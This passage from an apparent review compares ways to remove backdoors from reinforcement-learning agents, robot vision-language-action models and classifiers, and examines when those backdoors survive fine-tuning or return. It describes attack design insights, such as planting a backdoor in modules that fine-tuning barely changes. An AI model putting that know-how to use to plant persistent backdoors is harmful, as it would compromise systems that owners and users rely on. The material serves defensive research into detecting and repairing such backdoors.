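The paper's other attack edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no infected software to survive. Agents with this backdoor had average returns of −19.9 in Pong, 16.9 in Breakout and 263.5 in Space Invaders after BIRD. One likely reason is that the attack uses no false rewards, so the value network has no inflated predictions for BIRD's search to find. The attacker also chooses the edited weights to keep the first neuron on the path almost silent on clean screens, so clean training barely changes it.

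Most of the newer evidence comes from vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They usually learn by copying demonstrations, not from rewards. Developers release a base model, and users fine-tune it on clean demonstrations of their own tasks. If the base model has a backdoor, these users are in effect trying the simplest repair, retraining on clean data, without knowing it.

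*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor planted in the part of the model that processes images. The attacker trains this part to produce very different internal features for triggered and clean images, then trains the rest of the model on clean data alone. The rest never learns to handle the triggered features, so the robot fails when the trigger appears. After fine-tuning on new sets of tasks, attack success averaged between 90.6% and 97.9%. Those averages include the set of tasks on which the attacker planted the backdoor, whose figures are the same before and after fine-tuning. Without that set, the range is 87.5% to 97.7%.

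A later test found much less. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted BadVLA and a backdoor of their own in base models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data as a user would. The table shows average attack success after fine-tuning.

| Model and test | BadVLA | Zhou and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 45.2% | 85.9% |
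| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated tasks | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning may have differed between the two papers. BadVLA freezes the image-processing part of the model in its second training stage, but it is unclear from the main text whether that part stayed frozen in the fine-tuning test. If it did, fine-tuning could not have changed the weights that separate triggered images from clean ones. That would explain much of the gap, though the two tests also differ in how the base models were prepared.

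Zhou and colleagues measured which parts of a model change least when a user fine-tunes it. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then planted their backdoor only in the stable parts, and attack success after fine-tuning was 95.3%. It was 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model and 10.8% when they put it in the parts that change most.

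Both papers calculate attack success in the same way:

attack success = (1 − T ÷ T₀) × (C ÷ C₀), with a maximum of 1.

T and C are the attacked robot's success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are those of a robot without a backdoor. The formula can give a positive attack success rate even when the trigger no longer does harm. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, the robot succeeded in 77.5% of tasks with the trigger and 76.0% without it, but attack success was still 15.3% because the robot had become worse at the tasks with or without the trigger. Some of BadVLA's remaining attack success has the same cause. On one set of tasks, the trigger lowered the robot's success rate only from 75.5% to 67.8%, yet the formula gives 22.9%. This problem doesn't explain the high figures for Zhou and colleagues' own attack, since in simulation the trigger usually lowered the robot's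 success rate from around 90% to 5% or less.

The result on the real arm is weaker evidence because a robot without a backdoor completed only 29.3% of the tasks, so the success rate could not fall far. The drop was still large on each of the three tasks, for example from 44% to 8% when the robot had to knock over an object.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) measures the attacker's success directly, over 500 triggered episodes per setting. The attack succeeded in 86.4% of them before any repair, 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and 73.4% after 5,000. The paper suggests that part of the decline is a general loss of skill. That could be true at 5,000 steps, when success on clean tasks had fallen from 95.2% to 90.2%. But at 1,000 steps, clean success had fallen by only 0.6 points and attack success by 9, so the fine-tuning must have weakened the backdoor itself a little. The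 further 4-point drop in attack success could be due to chance, and the test can't show whether the decline would have continued with more fine-tuning.

These attacks suggest that a repair should concentrate on the parts of the model that a user's fine-tuning hardly changes. An owner could train those parts at a higher learning rate or reset some of them. Zhou and colleagues tried an audit that resets selected modules, but resetting a fifth of them lowered attack success only to 90.4%. They did not follow the reset with training on the trigger, the step that made neuron resets work in BIRD.

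*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed a range of ordinary backdoors in language-model agents through later fine-tuning. Some disappeared, some partly survived, and others persisted. Some agents stopped taking the malicious action but could still recognise the trigger. A test that counts malicious actions would miss this, and an attacker may only need to reconnect the trigger to the action to restore the backdoor.

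### Backdoors that a repair hides

The linear policy from the discussion of fine-tuning shows how a backdoor can return with no attacker present. Suppose a repair widens the good action's lead on clean states to 6 points, but the trigger still adds 5 points to the bad action. With the trigger, the good action is still 1 point ahead, and the agent picks the bad one 27% of the time. Later training reduces the clean lead to 4 points, perhaps because the algorithm rewards randomness to encourage exploration, as PPO often does. The good action's probability on clean states falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, but the bad action's probability with the trigger rises from 27% to 73%.

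Two studies in 2024 looked for hidden backdoors of this kind in image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that had passed through several published defences and retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. The number of poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned.

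All the defended classifiers quickly relearned the backdoor when trained on poisoned images. Attack success rose by about 82 points on average after a pruning defence and 85 after a fine-tuning defence. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor didn't learn one from the same images, so the defended ones must have kept something that made relearning easy. The test measures how much of the backdoor is left. It doesn't show what ordinary clean training would do, because the poisoned images supply the wrong answer.

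One repair passed. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels, average attack success was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining. The same kind of repair with a reconstructed trigger did not hold. They explain this by mixing the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W_t = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁.

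The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. After the repair with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed off until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network's weights. After the other repairs, attack success passed 20% when t was not far below one half. Those repairs had moved the network just far enough to switch the backdoor off, so a few poisoned images could switch it back on.

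Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, moves the repaired weights further from the backdoored ones. At each update, it steps a fixed distance from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. Each update therefore corrects a network in which the backdoor is partly active again. With reconstructed triggers, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the retraining, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. An owner of a trojaned policy also has the old weights, so BIRD or SHINE could use the same step. If policies behave like classifiers, SHINE's nearly exact triggers should already give more durable repairs than the rougher triggers of BIRD and PolicyCleanse.

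Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on defended classifiers, without changing the classifiers. They did this both with full access to the network and with only the ability to query it. On CIFAR-10, the defences had cut average attack success to 17%, but with full access the altered triggers raised it to 93.9%.

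That number is less alarming than it looks because the same search also fools control networks that never had a backdoor. This happens because small, carefully chosen changes can mislead almost any image classifier. The table shows average attack success with the altered triggers.

| Network and images | Full access, never backdoored | Full access, defended | Queries only, never backdoored | Queries only, defended |
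|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a surviving backdoor can account for only about 9 of the 94 points, or 3 of the 60 when the attacker can only send queries. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the defended networks were 27 to 31 points more vulnerable than the clean ones.

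Zhu and colleagues also found that the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor responded to the trigger in much the same way before and after each defence. The responses were especially similar after a defence that resets the network's last layer. Such a reset disconnects the neurons that detect the trigger from the attacker's class but leaves the neurons themselves in place, and BIRD's reset may do the same.

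*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) repeated a query-only version of the test on traffic sign classifiers. Attack success against the paper's own pruning method stayed below 50% in half the cases. A rival defence did better at keeping images out of the attacker's class, but its classifiers misread the altered images about as often as the pruned ones did. Such errors matter for agents even when they aren't the attacker's chosen ones, because an attacker who wants a Breakout player to miss the ball doesn't care which wrong move it makes.

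An attacker can also hide the backdoor before delivering the model. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), the attacker plants a backdoor in a classifier and then suppresses it until attack success is between 0.07% and 0.60%, so even testing with the real trigger would not reveal it. After later fine-tuning, attack success on three networks was 93% to 97% with a simple patch and 49% to 85% with a more complex trigger. In one network, the backdoor returned most strongly when fine-tuning changed only the last few layers, a common way to adapt a model with little compute.

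### What a test for re-emergence would measure

The researchers whose policy repairs are described in earlier sections measure triggered return once, after the repair. None reports training the repaired agent further and then testing the trigger again. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks on BIRD change how the attacker plants the backdoor, so they don't show whether a finished repair lasts.

A proper test would start with agents that the researchers trojaned themselves, so that they know the real trigger, and benign agents that go through the same repair and later training. The researchers would measure clean and triggered return right after the repair, then search for more damaging variants of the trigger. They would then continue ordinary training with true rewards and repeat the measurements at intervals. This invented example continues with the Breakout agent from the beginning, which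 scored 300 on clean screens and 20 with the patch before its repair.

| Score | Right after repair | After a million more steps |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 285 | 300 |
| Attacker's trigger | 230 | 90 |
| Most damaging variant | 150 | 60 |
| Benign agent, most damaging variant | 160 | 170 |

Recovery falls from 75% to 25%, but the owner would see only the improvement on clean screens. Right after the repair, the variants are weak evidence of a backdoor because they harm the benign agent almost as much. After the extra training, the gap between 60 and 170 is good evidence that the backdoor has returned. Without the benign agent, the researchers would face the same problem as in the CIFAR-10 results above.

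The trigger variants should suit the kind of trigger. For a patch, they could include other positions, sizes and brightnesses, as well as small changes that a search finds. For a trigger made of an opponent's moves, they could include longer or shorter pauses and slightly different sequences. The search should have the same budget for the repaired and the benign agents, and each variant should appear on more than one schedule, as with the offline agents.

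Research on language models offers useful designs for the later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) first fine-tunes on clean data for the task on which the attacker planted the backdoor, then on unrelated tasks, code and mathematics. For a game agent, the equivalent would be more training on the same game, then on a changed version of it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tests agents through both supervised and reinforcement learning stages. It keeps the attacker's data separate from the developer's and pairs each of 100 triggered test cases with a clean counterpart.

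Two additional tests would help explain why a backdoor came back. Researchers could run the later training once with the original software and once with a clean copy. If the backdoor came back only with the original, that would point to an infected component. They could also adapt Min and colleagues' test by adding a few triggered steps with false rewards and counting how many the repaired agent needs before its return collapses when the trigger is present. TrojDRL showed that benign agents can learn a backdoor too, so the useful measure is how much faster the repaired agent learns it than a benign one.

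An owner who doesn't have the attacker's trigger can run only part of this test. The restored trigger is a poor substitute, because the repair trained the agent to ignore exactly that pattern. The owner would learn more by searching for a new trigger after each round of training than by testing the restored one again.

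## What the repairs cost and what each one needs

An owner choosing a repair has to compare results that separate groups measured in different ways. Each cell in the table below gives the clean cost and then the recovery, both calculated from the published scores and rounded to whole percentages. Chen and colleagues measured clean fine-tuning and BIRD on the same 45 policies. Yuan and colleagues measured direct retraining (PPO without a restored trigger) and SHINE on a different set.

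| Scenario | Clean fine-tuning | BIRD | Direct retraining | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | – | – | 58% / 6% | −8% / 107% |
| Breakout | −6% / 1% | −7% / 90% | 2% / 67% | −14% / 206% |
| Space Invaders | −1% / 0% | 13% / 89% | −6% / 92% | −22% / 126% |
| Qbert | 2% / 0% | 1% / 94% | – | – |
| Seaquest | −4% / 1% | −1% / 98% | – | – |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 1% / 0% | 6% / 95% | 1% / 79% | 0% / 99% |
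| StarCraft, COMA | 3% / 4% | 4% / 97% | −1% / 78% | −1% / 88% |
| You Shall Not Pass | −1% / 5% | 9% / 83% | 23% / 31% | 1% / 95% |
| Sumo | −4% / 7% | 6% / 79% | 20% / 70% | −14% / 116% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | −2% / −4% | 11% / 76% | 2% / 60% | −2% / 101% |

BIRD and fine-tuning can be compared fairly because the same group tested both on the same policies. Over nine scenarios, BIRD lowered ordinary performance by an average of 4.5%, while fine-tuning raised it by 1.3%, so removing the backdoor left it roughly 6 points lower than fine-tuning did. The largest loss, 13% in Space Invaders, is also one of the least certain because those policies' scores vary so much. The strongest evidence that BIRD does some harm is the QMIX teams' 6% loss, which is about 3.3 standard errors.

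PolicyCleanse has no column because Guo and colleagues published its winning rates only as a bar chart and reported none against an ordinary opponent. The nearest substitute is a test by Chen, Chin and colleagues, in which PolicyCleanse closed 41% of the gap between a trojaned humanoid runner and a benign one.

Gong and colleagues tested TrajDeleter on poison without a trigger, so its recovery has to be measured against agents trained on clean data. With 1% and 5% of the trajectories poisoned, TrajDeleter recovered 95% and 105% of the lost return in Hopper, 111% and 98% in Walker2D, and 154% and 73% in Half-Cheetah. The Half-Cheetah figures vary so much because the poison had lowered those agents' return by only 498 and 306 points, and ordinary differences between training runs can be that large.

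When Gong and colleagues used TrajDeleter to delete and relearn the same harmless trajectories up to ten times, the agents' clean returns stayed within 4% of the originals'. But each round had a million steps of learning for every 10,000 of deletion, so ordinary training had plenty of time to repair any damage.

### Why BIRD and SHINE can't be ranked from these figures

SHINE has the better figures in most of the shared scenarios, but the two methods were tested too differently to rank. Chen and colleagues put the trigger on every state, while Yuan and colleagues showed it with a set probability at each step. Before repair, the COMA teams won 1.3% of their triggered games in the BIRD test and 62.0% in the SHINE test. If both repairs had raised the win rate to 85%, recovery would have been 91% for BIRD and 67% for SHINE. Yuan and colleagues also tried the every-state schedule in Pong and Breakout,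 but they don't report scores from before the repair, so recovery can't be calculated.

The tests also differ. For the Atari agents, BIRD's main results are for backdoors that cause random actions, while SHINE's are for backdoors with one target action. Yuan and colleagues cut their games short, which lowers their Breakout scores. The QMIX teams won 99.6% of their clean games in one test and 74.4% in the other, so they probably fought different battles or trained for different lengths of time.

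SHINE's gains in clean score reflect how weak the trojaned agents were more than how well the repair works. The clean score rose by 8% to 22% in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and sumo, where the trojaned agent had started 13% to 19% below a benign agent. In Space Invaders, for example, the score rose from 685 to 835, and a benign agent scored 836. In the other four scenarios, the gap was under 5% and the clean score changed by less than 2%.

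Yuan and colleagues suspect that retraining helps an agent generalise, but SHINE never raised the clean score of benign agents by more than about 1%. A simpler explanation for the trojaned agents' improvement is that they hadn't finished learning, perhaps because the poisoning had interfered with their training, and SHINE gave them more time to learn.

The benign agents also allow a fairer measure of recovery. Measured against a benign agent's score in the same operating environment, SHINE recovers between 88% and 100% in seven of the eight scenarios. Breakout remains an outlier because even the benign agent scores badly in that environment. BIRD's recovery can't be measured this way because Chen and colleagues' results table omits their benign policies' scores.

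### Where the lost performance goes

Some of the loss in clean performance comes from forgetting. When Gong and colleagues left out the convergence phase, the auditor's recognition rate for trajectories the agent was supposed to keep fell by 9.6% in Hopper, 8.6% in Half-Cheetah and 4.0% in Walker2D, which suggests that the forgetting phase also makes the agent forget some of what it should keep.

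BIRD's resets also remove capacity. If its two-player victims were like Guo and colleagues' versions, with two layers of 128 units, resetting 10 to 30 neurons would wipe 4% to 12% of the hidden units. Clean scores in those games fell by 6% to 11%. That is consistent with small networks losing more performance from resets, but training on the trigger could also have caused the drop. Chen and colleagues tested BIRD without the reset, but their table gives only triggered scores for that test, so it can't separate the two causes.

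The KL limit protects clean play, and loosening it can do damage that a test with the trigger won't reveal. With the loosest limit that Yuan and colleagues tried in Pong, clean performance fell by 51%, but recovery with the trigger present was still 105%.

Mistaking clean states for triggered ones, or the reverse, has a similar effect. SHINE's trigger search includes a penalty that keeps the restored trigger small. When Yuan and colleagues tripled the penalty, recovery in Pong was 95%, but the loss in clean performance rose to 23%. A stronger penalty probably drops useful pixels from the trigger, which makes it harder to tell clean screens from triggered ones.

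Yuan and colleagues also tried replacing SHINE's trigger search with STRIP, a method for detecting triggered inputs to classifiers. StarCraft teams repaired this way lost 12% (QMIX) and 17% (COMA) of their clean winning rate, while the same teams lost less than 1% when repaired with SHINE. They attribute the weaker results of all the classifier methods to inaccurate triggers. Sorting states incorrectly would explain why clean play got worse too.

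### What the owner must have

All the repairs below need the policy's weights. The compute figures come from different machines and tasks, so they indicate scale only.

| Repair | Trigger | Value network | Environment | Failed episodes | Training data | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Not needed | Not for behaviour cloning | Clean, or clean recordings | No | No | 200 passes through 1,000 games in one test |
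| PolicyCleanse | Finds its own, opponent moves only | No | Clean simulator that can return to a recorded state | Generates its own | No | 2.5 to 6 hours of search, 2 hours of repair |
| SHINE | Finds its own | Only for COMA teams | The one the agent works in, with the trigger appearing | Yes | No | 12 hours of search, 5 hours of retraining on one graphics card |
| BIRD | Finds its own | Yes, the agent's own | Clean | No | No | At most half the run time of the "safe subspace" filter |
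| TrajDeleter | Not needed | Yes (Q-function) | None | No | Full dataset and a list of bad trajectories | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Training afresh | Not needed | No | Trusted environment, or none if offline | No | Trusted dataset if offline | 3.3 to 3.7 hours for an offline robot agent |

BIRD suits an owner who has a trustworthy simulator and the agent's value network, and who wants to check the agent before anyone relies on it. It doesn't require an attack to have happened. If the value network is missing or may have been replaced, PolicyCleanse is an alternative for two-player games, though the evidence that its repair works is weaker.

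SHINE suits a deployed agent that has started to fail, and it can work with few recorded failures. When Yuan and colleagues cut the Pong records from 1,000 games with 100 failures to 200 games with 20 failures, the repaired agent's score in the operating environment fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. But SHINE can't remove a backdoor until the attacker has triggered it, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could do serious harm in critical applications. For a car, where 20 failures could mean 20 crashes, I would try BIRD before deployment, even in an imperfect simulator, and keep SHINE in reserve.

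An owner who already knows the exact trigger can skip the search for it, which takes 12 of SHINE's 17 hours, and can probably skip BIRD's reset too.

When all the poisoned trajectories are known, exact retraining is the safer choice for an offline agent unless the agent is too large to retrain.

### When to train a new agent instead

Repair doesn't always save computing. SHINE took 17 hours on one professional graphics card, while Kiourti and colleagues' machine needed roughly 10 card-hours to train an Atari agent. The hardware and training algorithms differ, but it seems clear that SHINE saves little or no computing for an Atari agent. Yuan and colleagues defend the run time as within the normal range for training such agents, but if repair takes as long as training, that is also a reason to train a new agent instead.

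A new agent may also play better than a repaired one. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the benign agents beat the repaired ones on clean states by 6% in Pong, 8% in Breakout and 6% in sumo, but the difference was almost zero in Space Invaders and for the StarCraft teams. A new agent also has no traces of the old backdoor that later training could revive.

This only applies if the owner can afford the new training run and trust its environment, which SHINE's intended user can't. But for a small agent with a trustworthy simulator or dataset and clean training software, I see little reason to prefer any of the repairs to a new training run.

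### Who has checked the results

BIRD and SHINE share two authors, Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song, who also co-wrote BackdooRL, the attack both papers use in their two-player game tests. (Junfeng Guo, the first author of PolicyCleanse, is a different person.) Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, though the overlap is no reason to doubt their numbers.

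These researchers also did not compare the methods directly. Yuan and colleagues left BIRD out because it needs a clean environment, though they could have relaxed that condition as they did for the "safe subspace" filter of Bharti and colleagues. Neither group tested PolicyCleanse, which had no public implementation.

The filter shows why results from different papers should be compared with caution. Chen and colleagues found that it partly restored trojaned Breakout agents. Yuan and colleagues ran the official code on their own trojaned Breakout agent, tried several settings and reported the best result. The agent scored 2.5 with the filter and 16.4 without a defence. Shorter games and a different version of the attack may explain some of the difference between the two papers' findings.

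The most useful test by another group is in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, which tried both methods on agents trojaned with TrojDRL. Average returns after the two repairs were within 5% of each other in Pong and Space Invaders, but SHINE's was 20% higher in Breakout. A test by Chen, Chin and colleagues adds some support for BIRD, mainly in Pong. The scores from Yu and colleagues appear to be rescaled, so they don't count as a separate check.

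A shared set of trojaned agents would settle many of these questions. The obvious candidate is TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trojaned reinforcement learning agents, public datasets and a public leaderboard. TrojAI added trojan removal to its goals in 2022, but it is unclear whether any team had to repair one of the reinforcement learning agents. For AI models in general, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean.

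The programme paid for part of the work on BIRD, and three of TrojDRL's four authors took part in the programme. Yet the tests of BIRD, SHINE, PolicyCleanse and TrajDeleter all use other agents. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which describes an open-source tool for planting trojans, includes an agent for the Atari game Boxing that averaged 52.22 on clean screens and −62.69 with the trigger over 100 games. A repair that raised the triggered score to zero would have a recovery of 55%, and anyone with the tool could train a similar agent to test a repair.

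The final report's agents would be a harder test. Like Vyas and colleagues' agent, they have to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the backdoor makes them step into it when they see the trigger. In one version, the trigger replaces every value o in the observation with a·o + b. SHINE and BIRD both look for small triggers, so they would probably miss it.

In another version, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which shifts within the agent's view as the agent walks. These agents could provide the moving-trigger test that neither Chen and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues managed to build.
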